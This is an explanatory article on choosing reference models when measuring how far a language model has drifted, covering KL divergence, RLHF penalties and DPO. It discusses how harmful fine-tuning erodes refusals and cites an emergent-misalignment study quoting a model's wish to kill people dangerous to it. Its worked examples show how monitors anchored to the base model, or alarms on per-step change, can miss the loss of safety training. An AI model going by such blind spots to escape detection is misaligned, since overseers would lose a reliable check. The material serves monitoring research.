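# Choosing the reference point when measuring how far a model has moved

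## What it means to measure a model's movement

A language model changes many times before anyone uses it, and often afterwards too. Researchers describe those changes by comparing the model with another one, usually an earlier version of itself. The model they compare it with is the anchor, and drift is the difference between the two, on stated inputs and by a stated measure. A drift figure, like an altitude, means nothing until someone chooses the zero point. Almost everyone measures altitude from sea level, but drift has no standard anchor, and a single model can have a dozen plausible ones.

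### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on turning base models into assistants, compares a base model and an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar, while Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, writes two sentences and stops.

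Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example prompts with good responses, which produces the SFT model. Preference tuning usually comes next. The model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, either through reinforcement learning or directly from the pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The final result is the chat model, which customers and researchers often fine-tune further on their own data.

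Each stage leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. Most companies keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the whole series for one family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The base model was trained in three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Three lines of post-training start from the base model. Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly, both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

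The names of the stages are less informative than they look. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces, so even the "base" model has seen the kind of material used in post-training. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of models before and after post-training, lists DPO before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 and after it for Apertus 1.5. DeepSeek-R1, in Lambert's account, went through SFT twice with reinforcement learning in between, so "the SFT model" could mean either of two checkpoints. Some developers have recently trained several specialists from a shared SFT model and then distilled them into one final model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, any of which could serve as an anchor. Sometimes the obvious anchor is unavailable. Qwen 3 32B's developer never released its base model, as Ettinger and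 colleagues point out, so nobody outside the company can measure from it.

### The four parts of a measurement

Anyone who measures drift has to choose a reference model (the anchor), the inputs to run both models on, the quantity to compare, and the distance that turns differences in that quantity into a number. People are least likely to debate the anchor when they forget that they chose it. The other three choices can change the result just as much, so it helps to see how they do before holding them fixed.

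Whether a measurement shows any drift can depend on the inputs. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) presents a method for making reasoning models safer and measures how far the trained model's output probabilities are from the base model's at each token of a response. The difference is large on safety prompts, throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but very small on general prompts. The models and the formula are the same in both cases, so a tester who had only general prompts would report that the training had hardly moved the model.

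The measured movement also depends on how the models are run, so the run settings count as part of the inputs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three quarters of them subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked it whether it would take more resources or authority than its task required, and compared its replies with those of a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers. When both models reasoned before answering, the harmful fine-tune gave the aligned answer 1.2 percentage points less often, a gap indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning switched off, the gap between the same two models was 30.4 points. The wording around a request matters too. In the discussion under *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, one participant found that the base model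 Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format, and all of them once the prompt included a sentence describing the assistant as helpful and polite.

To measure how far a model has moved, researchers compare output probabilities, activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input), or weights, which can be compared without any inputs. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence called SAFEHOLD against harmful fine-tuning, uses activations in one of its tests. The test measures the angle between the internal directions related to harmfulness in the fine-tuned model and those in the original aligned model. The angle was 54.4° on average without the defence and 20.4° with it.

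Many studies compare something coarser, the share of answers that a judge (usually another model) labels as refusals or as harmful, and the choice of label can reverse the sign of a change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked models through five passes over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness often fell while compliance with the test requests rose, so the model would look safer by the first measure and less safe by the second. The paper speculates that small models write such incoherent responses that the judges have trouble assessing them.

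Two models can also match on the chosen quantity and still differ in other ways. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same SFT to six models that differed in the last stretch of pretraining. Afterwards, the models scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. Their refusal rates then diverged under the same DPO recipe. The models already differed after SFT, but those three scores barely showed it.

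The distance may be a difference in percentages, an angle, or a divergence between probability distributions. Each needs a noise floor. Kaplan asked every model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should match. On the questions about resources and authority, they typically differed by about 3 points, so a fine-tuned model 2 points from its anchor on that test has shown no detectable drift.

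### KL divergence and its two directions

For output probabilities the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible outputs y it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is how much more probable P makes an output than Q does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over outputs drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if P sometimes produces an output to which Q gives zero probability.

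To get the drift of a model M from an anchor A, a researcher averages this over a set of inputs x:

$$\text{drift}(M, A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, A(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big]$$

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice, as Lambert describes, researchers sample responses from M, look up the probability that each model gives to every token, and average the differences in log-probability. In the formula, A is the anchor, x stands for the inputs, the output probabilities are the quantity being compared, and KL is the distance.

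The result depends on the order of M and A. With M first, as above, the average is over what the new model writes, and the result is large when the new model often writes text that the anchor would rarely write. Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalizes this version, called the reverse KL. With A first, the average is over what the anchor writes, and the result is large when the new model has stopped producing text that the anchor produced often.

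Suppose a chat model refuses some request with probability 0.9 and a fine-tune of it refuses with probability 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats with the fine-tune first and 0.37 nats with the chat model first. Both values are correct, so a reader needs to know the direction to interpret a reported KL divergence. The everyday phrase "KL distance", which Lambert uses while noting that it is loose, makes it easy to forget to state the direction.

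### One fine-tune and two anchors

Take one harmful request and sort every response into two classes, refusals and the rest. The base model refuses with probability 0.1. Post-training raises this to 0.9 in the chat model. Somebody then fine-tunes the chat model on other data, and the probability falls back to 0.1. With the base model as anchor, the fine-tune's divergence is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.9} = 0$$

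and with the chat model as anchor it is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx -0.22 + 1.98 = 1.76 \text{ nats.}$$

The table adds a checkpoint from halfway through the last fine-tune, with each model's divergence from either anchor (the model first, the anchor second).

| Model | Probability of refusal | Nats from the base model | Nats from the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0 | 1.76 |
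| Chat model | 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Halfway through the fine-tune | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Finished fine-tune | 0.1 | 0 | 1.76 |

A monitor that measures divergence from the base model would show it falling from 1.76 to 0.51 to 0 during the fine-tune, while the model loses its safety training. The final divergence is zero only when responses are grouped into the two classes. Grouping outputs can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the divergence over full responses could be well above zero if the fine-tuned model and the base model phrase their answers differently.

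In the same example, KL divergence does not add up along a path. It is 1.76 nats from the base model to the chat model and another 1.76 from the chat model to the fine-tune, but 0 from the base model to the fine-tune. Ordinary distances can behave this way too, since a round trip ends where it began. But KL divergence can also be larger than the sum of its parts, which an ordinary distance cannot. The first half of the fine-tuning measures 0.51 nats and the second half 0.37, for a total of 0.88, but the divergence from start to finish is 1.76. So a researcher who knows how far each stage moved a model cannot work out how far it moved overall, and has to compare the endpoints directly.

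The fall in refusals in the example is realistic. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a response opens with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92, across five models, to between 0.03 and 0.07. The example's figure for the base model is less certain. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found near-zero refusal in base checkpoints, but the three base models in *base llms refuse too* refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Differences in prompts and pretraining data probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, since developers now filter pretraining data for safety and sometimes mix in instructions. If the base model in the example refused with probability 0.48, the fine-tune would lie 0.34 nats from it instead of 0. Measuring from the base model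 would then no longer hide the loss of refusals completely, but would still understate it fivefold.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version, and a further fine-tune of that version on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had shown that training on such code makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Giordani took one of those answers, a wish to kill people who are dangerous to the model, and computed the probability each of the three models assigned to it. The instruction-tuned model gave it a low probability, which fell further as the sentence grew more unethical. The base model and the insecure-code model gave it a much higher probability, and their curves nearly coincided. The fine-tune therefore appears to have learned something new and alarming when measured from the instruction-tuned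 model, but to have mostly returned to the base model's behavior when measured from the base model. Giordani argues from this that training on insecure code eroded earlier safety training and taught little that was new.

Giordani's activation results support the same conclusion. At each layer, Giordani took the average difference in activations between the instruction-tuned and base models as a direction, and measured the positions of all three models along it. The insecure-code model was close to the instruction-tuned model in the early layers and moved towards the base model in the deeper ones. This is decent evidence of a return along that direction, but it does not rule out new changes in other directions, because a change at right angles to this one does not affect a model's position along it.

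### Historical, moving and counterfactual anchors

The base model and the chat model in the example are both historical anchors, which are earlier checkpoints. Measuring from a historical anchor includes every change since that checkpoint, intended or not.

A moving anchor is updated as the model trains. It may be the checkpoint from the latest step of training or an average of recent ones. It measures how fast the model is changing now, but it can miss slow, steady change. If the chat model above moves from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight equal steps of 0.1, each step is at most 0.045 nats from the one before it, and the eight distances add up to 0.22 nats. An alarm set at 0.1 nats per step would never go off, although the model ends 1.76 nats from where it began.

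A counterfactual anchor is a model that shows what would have resulted without the thing under study. Usually someone has to train it. One example is Kaplan's control fine-tune, a copy trained on correct medical advice. It had the same questions, number of examples and amount of training as the harmful version, and lacked only the harmful content. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control 78.6%, and a fine-tune on harmful advice alone 62.3%. The drift is therefore 24.8 points measured from the unmodified model and 16.3 measured from the control. The other 8.5 points appear to come from fine-tuning itself, but this is uncertain because the test had only 35 questions and Kaplan treats a difference of that size as within the noise. The choice of reference point made little difference on the questions about resources and authority (11.1 points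 against 12.1), because training on correct advice had barely changed those answers.

One study can use more than one kind of reference point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects that Betley and colleagues discovered, measures how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change from before fine-tuning to after. It also pairs every harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. An absolute safety score for the finished model would combine behaviour caused by the fine-tune with behaviour that was already there.

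Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, drew a similar distinction for agents in simulated worlds, where the environment moves rather than the model. They found that a penalty for departing from the starting state can lead an agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards and let it break, as it would have without the agent. Both incentives disappear if the baseline is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at the latest step, but a simple comparison with that state misses delayed harm. If the agent sets a vase on the belt and it breaks several steps later, the vase is broken in the baseline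 too. They fixed this by also comparing how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing more.

### Three uses of an anchor

Developers use anchors to penalize change during training. In reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the anchor, which is called the reference policy in a training objective. Lambert notes that the reference policy is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The anchor affects how the model turns out, so a poor choice harms the model during training.

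Researchers also use anchors to explain change. In model diffing, they compare the internals or outputs of two related models to find what training did. *base llms refuse too* compared chat models with their base models and found that, in two of the three families, fine-tuning seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already built. Before the comparison, the researchers had assumed that chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning.

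The remaining use of measuring movement is to test whether something has been removed from a model. In unlearning, a developer tries to remove the effect of some of the training data, so the natural reference point is a model retrained from scratch without that data. A large distance from the original model does not prove that the unlearning worked, because damage to unrelated abilities would also increase that distance.

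## Penalizing distance from a fixed reference policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward, a number that rates each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model with the highest average reward gives the single highest-scoring response every time, because any probability it puts on other responses lowers its average. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which training on the reward alone made models less fluent and more repetitive. Even a perfect reward would not stop the model from settling on one response, and a model that can write only one thing is not much use. Developers therefore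 subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from an anchor.

### The objective and its optimum

Write π for the model in training, which the field calls the policy, π_ref for the reference policy, and r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

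The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of reverse KL divergence from the reference policy. Training usually starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, so the penalty is zero at first.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one:

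$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

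$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Z(x) depends only on the reference policy and the rewards, so training can change only the last term. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

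$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The final odds are the anchor's odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward.

### The same reward with two anchors

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three responses: a poor one with reward 0, a fair one with reward 1 and the best one with reward 2. The factors exp(reward/β) are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The table shows these factors applied to a narrow anchor, which almost never gives the best response, and a broad anchor, which gives it fairly often.

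| Response | Narrow anchor | After training | Broad anchor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (reward 0) | 0.70 | 0.448 | 0.30 | 0.083 |
| Fair (reward 1) | 0.29 | 0.505 | 0.40 | 0.302 |
| Best (reward 2) | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.30 | 0.615 |

The best response ends with a probability of about 5% with the narrow anchor and 62% with the broad one. More training would not raise either probability, because both are already optimal for the penalized objective. With the narrow anchor, a policy that always gave the best response would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61, for a total of −2.61. Staying at the anchor scores 0.31, and the optimum scores 0.45.

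The formula also shows that training can preserve faults that the anchor already has. Suppose the fair response comes in two versions, one with a subtle error that the reward model doesn't detect, and the narrow anchor produces the faulty version three times as often as the sound one. Both get the same reward, so the ratio stays at three to one for any β. The faulty version rises from 22% of all responses to 38%, because training favors fair responses over poor ones. The penalty applies only to changes from the anchor, so it doesn't discourage keeping the fault. A fault that the reward model does detect may also survive. For example, the poor response still makes up 45% of the output.

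The less often the anchor produces a good response, the more reward that response needs to become likely under the trained policy. The narrow anchor produces the fair response 29 times as often as the best one, so the best response would need β ln 29, or 3.37, more units of reward than the fair one to become equally likely. Its reward is only 1 unit higher. If the anchor gave a response probability zero, no finite reward could make the trained policy produce it.

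If a developer lowers β to 0.25, the best response reaches 64% with the narrow anchor, but the policy ends 2.68 nats away instead of 0.15. The weaker penalty also applies to every other response, including any that the reward model overrates.

### The anchor as a prior

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* is Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the original model's distribution conditioned on its text being inoffensive. In the example with the narrow anchor, the prior odds of the best response against the poor one are 1 to 70. exp(reward/β) is 7.39 times as large for the best response, so the posterior odds are 1 to 9.5. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole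 sequence of states instead of a single response.

This reading explains why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and varied, since conditioning changes a distribution only as far as the evidence requires. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the recipe succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that models degenerate when trained to maximize reward without the KL term, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well as the usual recipe.

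They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach it. The reference policy is part of the target, so a better algorithm or a longer run cannot make up for a badly chosen reference. Calling it a prior may make it sound more considered than it is. A prior should express how likely each response is to be good, but an SFT model's probabilities mostly reflect how common such text was in its training data.

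The Bayesian account describes the optimum, and real runs may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. At the same distance, the penalty yields a higher reward-model score but no more of what the reward was meant to measure. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

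### How DPO builds the anchor into its loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for π* for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of preferred (y_w) and rejected (y_l) responses:

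$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimization, the reference model introduces the KL constraint implicitly (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so there is no separate penalty term. The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) acts as a learned reward and measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model.

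The loss therefore depends on how much each response's probability has changed relative to the anchor, not on which response the model is more likely to write. Suppose the anchor gives the preferred response probability 0.01 and the rejected one 0.29, and training moves them to 0.04 and 0.20. The learned reward now ranks the pair correctly, because the preferred response's probability has quadrupled and the rejected one's has fallen, but the model is still five times as likely to write the rejected response.

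In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained Tulu 2 7B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, with β at 0.1. The learned reward, which is measured relative to the reference policy, was higher for the right response in 77.3% of held-out pairs. The model's own probability was higher for the right response in only 46.2% of pairs, barely up from 43.9% before training. Whether the model has learned the preferences therefore depends on whether it is measured relative to the reference policy.

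Some of the shortfall is due to length. People tend to prefer longer responses, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that four public preference-tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability, and 53% or 54% after a correction for length. They also worked out how a perfectly trained model would do. If a share α of people prefer y_w, then at the optimum

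$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the three-response example, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the best response to the fair one. With β at 1 and the narrow anchor, the optimal policy still writes the fair one 11 times as often. But DPO commonly uses a β of 0.1, and at that value the same preference multiplies the odds of the best response over the fair one by about 22,000, more than enough to overcome the anchor's odds of 29 to 1 against it. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at the median over a range of β, the four models should have ranked between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly by raw probability. So the formula for the optimum explains only a small part of the anchor's influence on these models. Most of it must come from training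 that ends far from the optimum.

Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that Tulu 2's own ranking was right 60.5% of the time with β at 0.01 and 68.0% at 0.005, but at 0.005 the model's output had degenerated. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. Tulu 2 scored 8.50 before training, 9.38 with β at 0.1, a peak of 10.46 at 0.02, and 7.86 at 0.01. An SFT model built on Mistral 7B peaked at 16.25 with β at 0.01. Earlier recipes for both models had set β to 0.1.

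Changes in token probabilities may explain why a low β is risky. The penalty applies to whole responses, so a low β lets the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously while the rest change little. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response had the largest drop in probability, and outputs grew longer.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing the reference policy, so that the learned reward was β times the log-probability of the response. They proved that this is equivalent to rewarding the model for high entropy, which means the method still has an implicit reference, an odd one that gives every possible response the same probability. Mistral's best score with this method was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for ordinary DPO, and its answers were twice as long.

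### A stronger model as the reference

The loss does not require the reference policy to be a copy of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues instead used two stronger models as references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40). The table gives the best score across the values of β they tried.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
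|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The strongest reference was not the best one for Mistral. Training Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference made it worse than before, and with β at 0.1 or below, it became degenerate. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only when it resembles the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, while Tulu 2 comes from the Llama family.

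The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on only four combinations. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are also not very similar, and even their tokenizers differ. Tulu 2's gain over its own copy is only 0.7 points, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral. Liu and colleagues say that they lack a good way to measure how similar two models are, and that estimating the KL divergence between them is too noisy. Without such a measure, a developer cannot tell in advance which reference will help.

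When the reference is a different model, it also guides the policy as well as restraining it. The loss compares the policy's log-odds for each pair with the reference's, so the policy has to match the reference's preferences before it can improve on them. The Mistral model ended at 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, so some of its gain may come from imitating the reference. The best β with this reference was 1.0, a hundred times larger than when the reference was a copy of the model itself, which is consistent with this reference being worth staying close to.

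### Distilled reference policies

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied a reference policy weakened by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Developers who want a small assistant often distill first, then run preference training on the small model with a copy of it as the reference policy. Distillation tends to keep the larger model's common outputs and lose its rare ones. The small model therefore gives little probability to parts of the full range of outputs, which Cha and Cho call low recall. They argue that developers should do the preference training first, on the larger model, and distill afterwards.

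Cha and Cho's first experiment uses points in a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight equal clusters in a three-by-three grid with an empty middle. A six-cluster model trained on samples from this distribution stands in for the larger model. Distillation then produces a model with four clusters, or three in a harsher version. The reward peaks at 10 in the center of one chosen cluster and falls with distance. They compared the two orders of training with DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, at several values of β and several training lengths, with 20 runs for each setting.

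Before training, the two references had similar average rewards, though the six-cluster model placed more than twice as many points near the maximum as the three-cluster one. After training, the gap was much wider. In nearly every setting, training before distillation gave a higher reward and put more of the final model's points in the target cluster. In most settings, results also varied less between runs. Extra training did not fix this for the models that had started from a distilled reference. With β at 1 or more, those models sometimes covered the true distribution better overall, but they did so by spreading probability widely, and they missed the target. The severity of the distillation is unclear because the paper gives its sharpening parameter as 10 in one place and 1.25 in another.

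The second experiment uses SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter model on 10 million texts it generated from the prompt "The". They distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters, sampling at a slightly lowered temperature of 0.95, which favors more likely text. The target was another 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8. Responses earned more reward when the target model assigned them higher probability, up to a cap that discouraged extreme cases. With both PPO and DPO, training before distillation gave higher reward and a closer match to the target than training after it. Recall was also better with PPO, but slightly worse with DPO. Each result is an average of three runs.

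In both experiments, changing the order of training changed more than the reference policy. The model that received the preference training was also larger in one order than in the other, and it had a different starting point. A six-cluster model may be easier to train than a four-cluster one, whatever the reference policy. Cha and Cho did not isolate the effect of the reference policy, which would require training the same small model twice, once with a copy of itself as the reference and once with the larger model.

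The SmolLM2 target is also a poor match for the argument, which is about rare, desirable behavior that distillation removes. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 favors a model's most probable text, so the experiment rewarded typical text, which the distilled model was least likely to have lost. The result supports the practical advice about order, at least for small models with a noiseless reward and one prompt, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. The experiment with clusters tests the explanation better because its target was a single cluster that the distilled model covered poorly.

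### Whether the DPO gradient vanishes

Cha and Cho explain the failure partly by a claim about DPO's gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. For a single pair, write Δ for the policy's log-odds ln(π(y_w)/π(y_l)), and c for the amount by which the anchor favors the rejected response, ln(π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)). The size of the gradient with respect to Δ is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta + c)\big)$$

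If distillation has nearly removed the preferred response, c is large. Cha and Cho then set Δ to about zero, which makes σ tiny, and conclude that such pairs receive almost no training signal.

But the policy starts training as a copy of the anchor, so Δ starts at −c, not zero. The two terms then cancel, and σ(0) is exactly one half, so every pair starts with the same weight, however badly the anchor ranks it. Cha and Cho's calculation, with Δ at zero, applies later in training, once the policy has made the preferred response as probable as the rejected one.

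A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches a correct ranking. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc). The loss always starts at 0.69, and the table lists the thresholds for β = 0.1.

| Anchor's odds for the rejected response | c in nats | σ at the start | σ when the policy ranks the two equally | Loss at that moment |
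|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 1 | 3.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 22,000 to 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Two responses of 200 tokens reach odds as extreme as those in the last row if they differ by an average of only a quarter of a nat per token. For such pairs, the signal fades almost completely before the ranking changes, while for a 29-to-1 pair it hardly fades at all.

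Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on a dataset of human preferences and tracked the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. When held-out loss was lowest, the trained policy had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the policy widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The original claim can hold from the first step if the policy and the reference start as different models. If the policy assigns equal probability to two responses and the reference makes the rejected one much more probable, the gradient starts out tiny. This could happen in Liu and colleagues' experiments with stronger references, but not in ordinary DPO.

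Cha and Cho argue similarly that, in PPO, the penalty on a response grows without limit as the anchor's probability for it approaches zero. They too assume that the policy already gives the response some fixed probability. The penalty starts at zero and rises only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two brings a penalty of 13.1β, which is large if β is 1 and the reward runs from 0 to 2, but not if β is 0.1.

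Their remaining explanation is simpler and more convincing. A policy learns only from the responses in its training data, and rare responses seldom appear there when the policy or its reference generates the data. The DPO runs on SmolLM2 sampled 256,000 responses in total. A response whose probability stayed at one in a million would have had less than a one-in-four chance of appearing even once.

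### Several reference policies at once

If one reference policy lacks good behavior that another has, a developer might want to use both. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single penalty with a weighted sum of the KL divergences from several references, with weights α_i summing to 1. Le, Tran and colleagues thought an exact solution too difficult, so they maximized a lower bound on the objective instead. The policy that maximizes this bound has the usual form, with a weighted harmonic mean of the references in place of π_ref.

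*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) found the exact solution. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}}$$

The several penalties therefore collapse into one, and the earlier derivation goes through unchanged:

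$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Using several references is equivalent to using a single reference that is their weighted geometric mean. If the penalty instead uses the forward KL, with each reference first and the policy second, the references combine into their arithmetic mean, and a different formula replaces the exponential.

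The kind of mean matters a great deal. The table shows the narrow and broad anchors from the earlier example combined with equal weights, using the same rewards and β = 1.

| Combined anchor | Poor, fair, best | Best response after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (Le and colleagues' approximation) | 0.542, 0.434, 0.025 | 10% |
| Geometric mean (exact, reverse KL) | 0.537, 0.399, 0.064 | 23% |
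| Arithmetic mean (exact, forward KL) | 0.500, 0.345, 0.155 | 52% |

The broad anchor alone gave 62% and the narrow one 5%. Under the reverse KL, adding the broad anchor helps, but the narrow one still keeps the result well below the halfway point. In the extreme case, a response that any one reference rules out has probability zero in the geometric mean, whereas the arithmetic mean keeps every response that at least one reference can produce. The arithmetic mean accounts for most of the difference in the table, since using it with the reverse KL would still give 44%. So a developer who adds references to widen what the model can learn will get less from the usual penalty than they might expect, and even less from the harmonic approximation.

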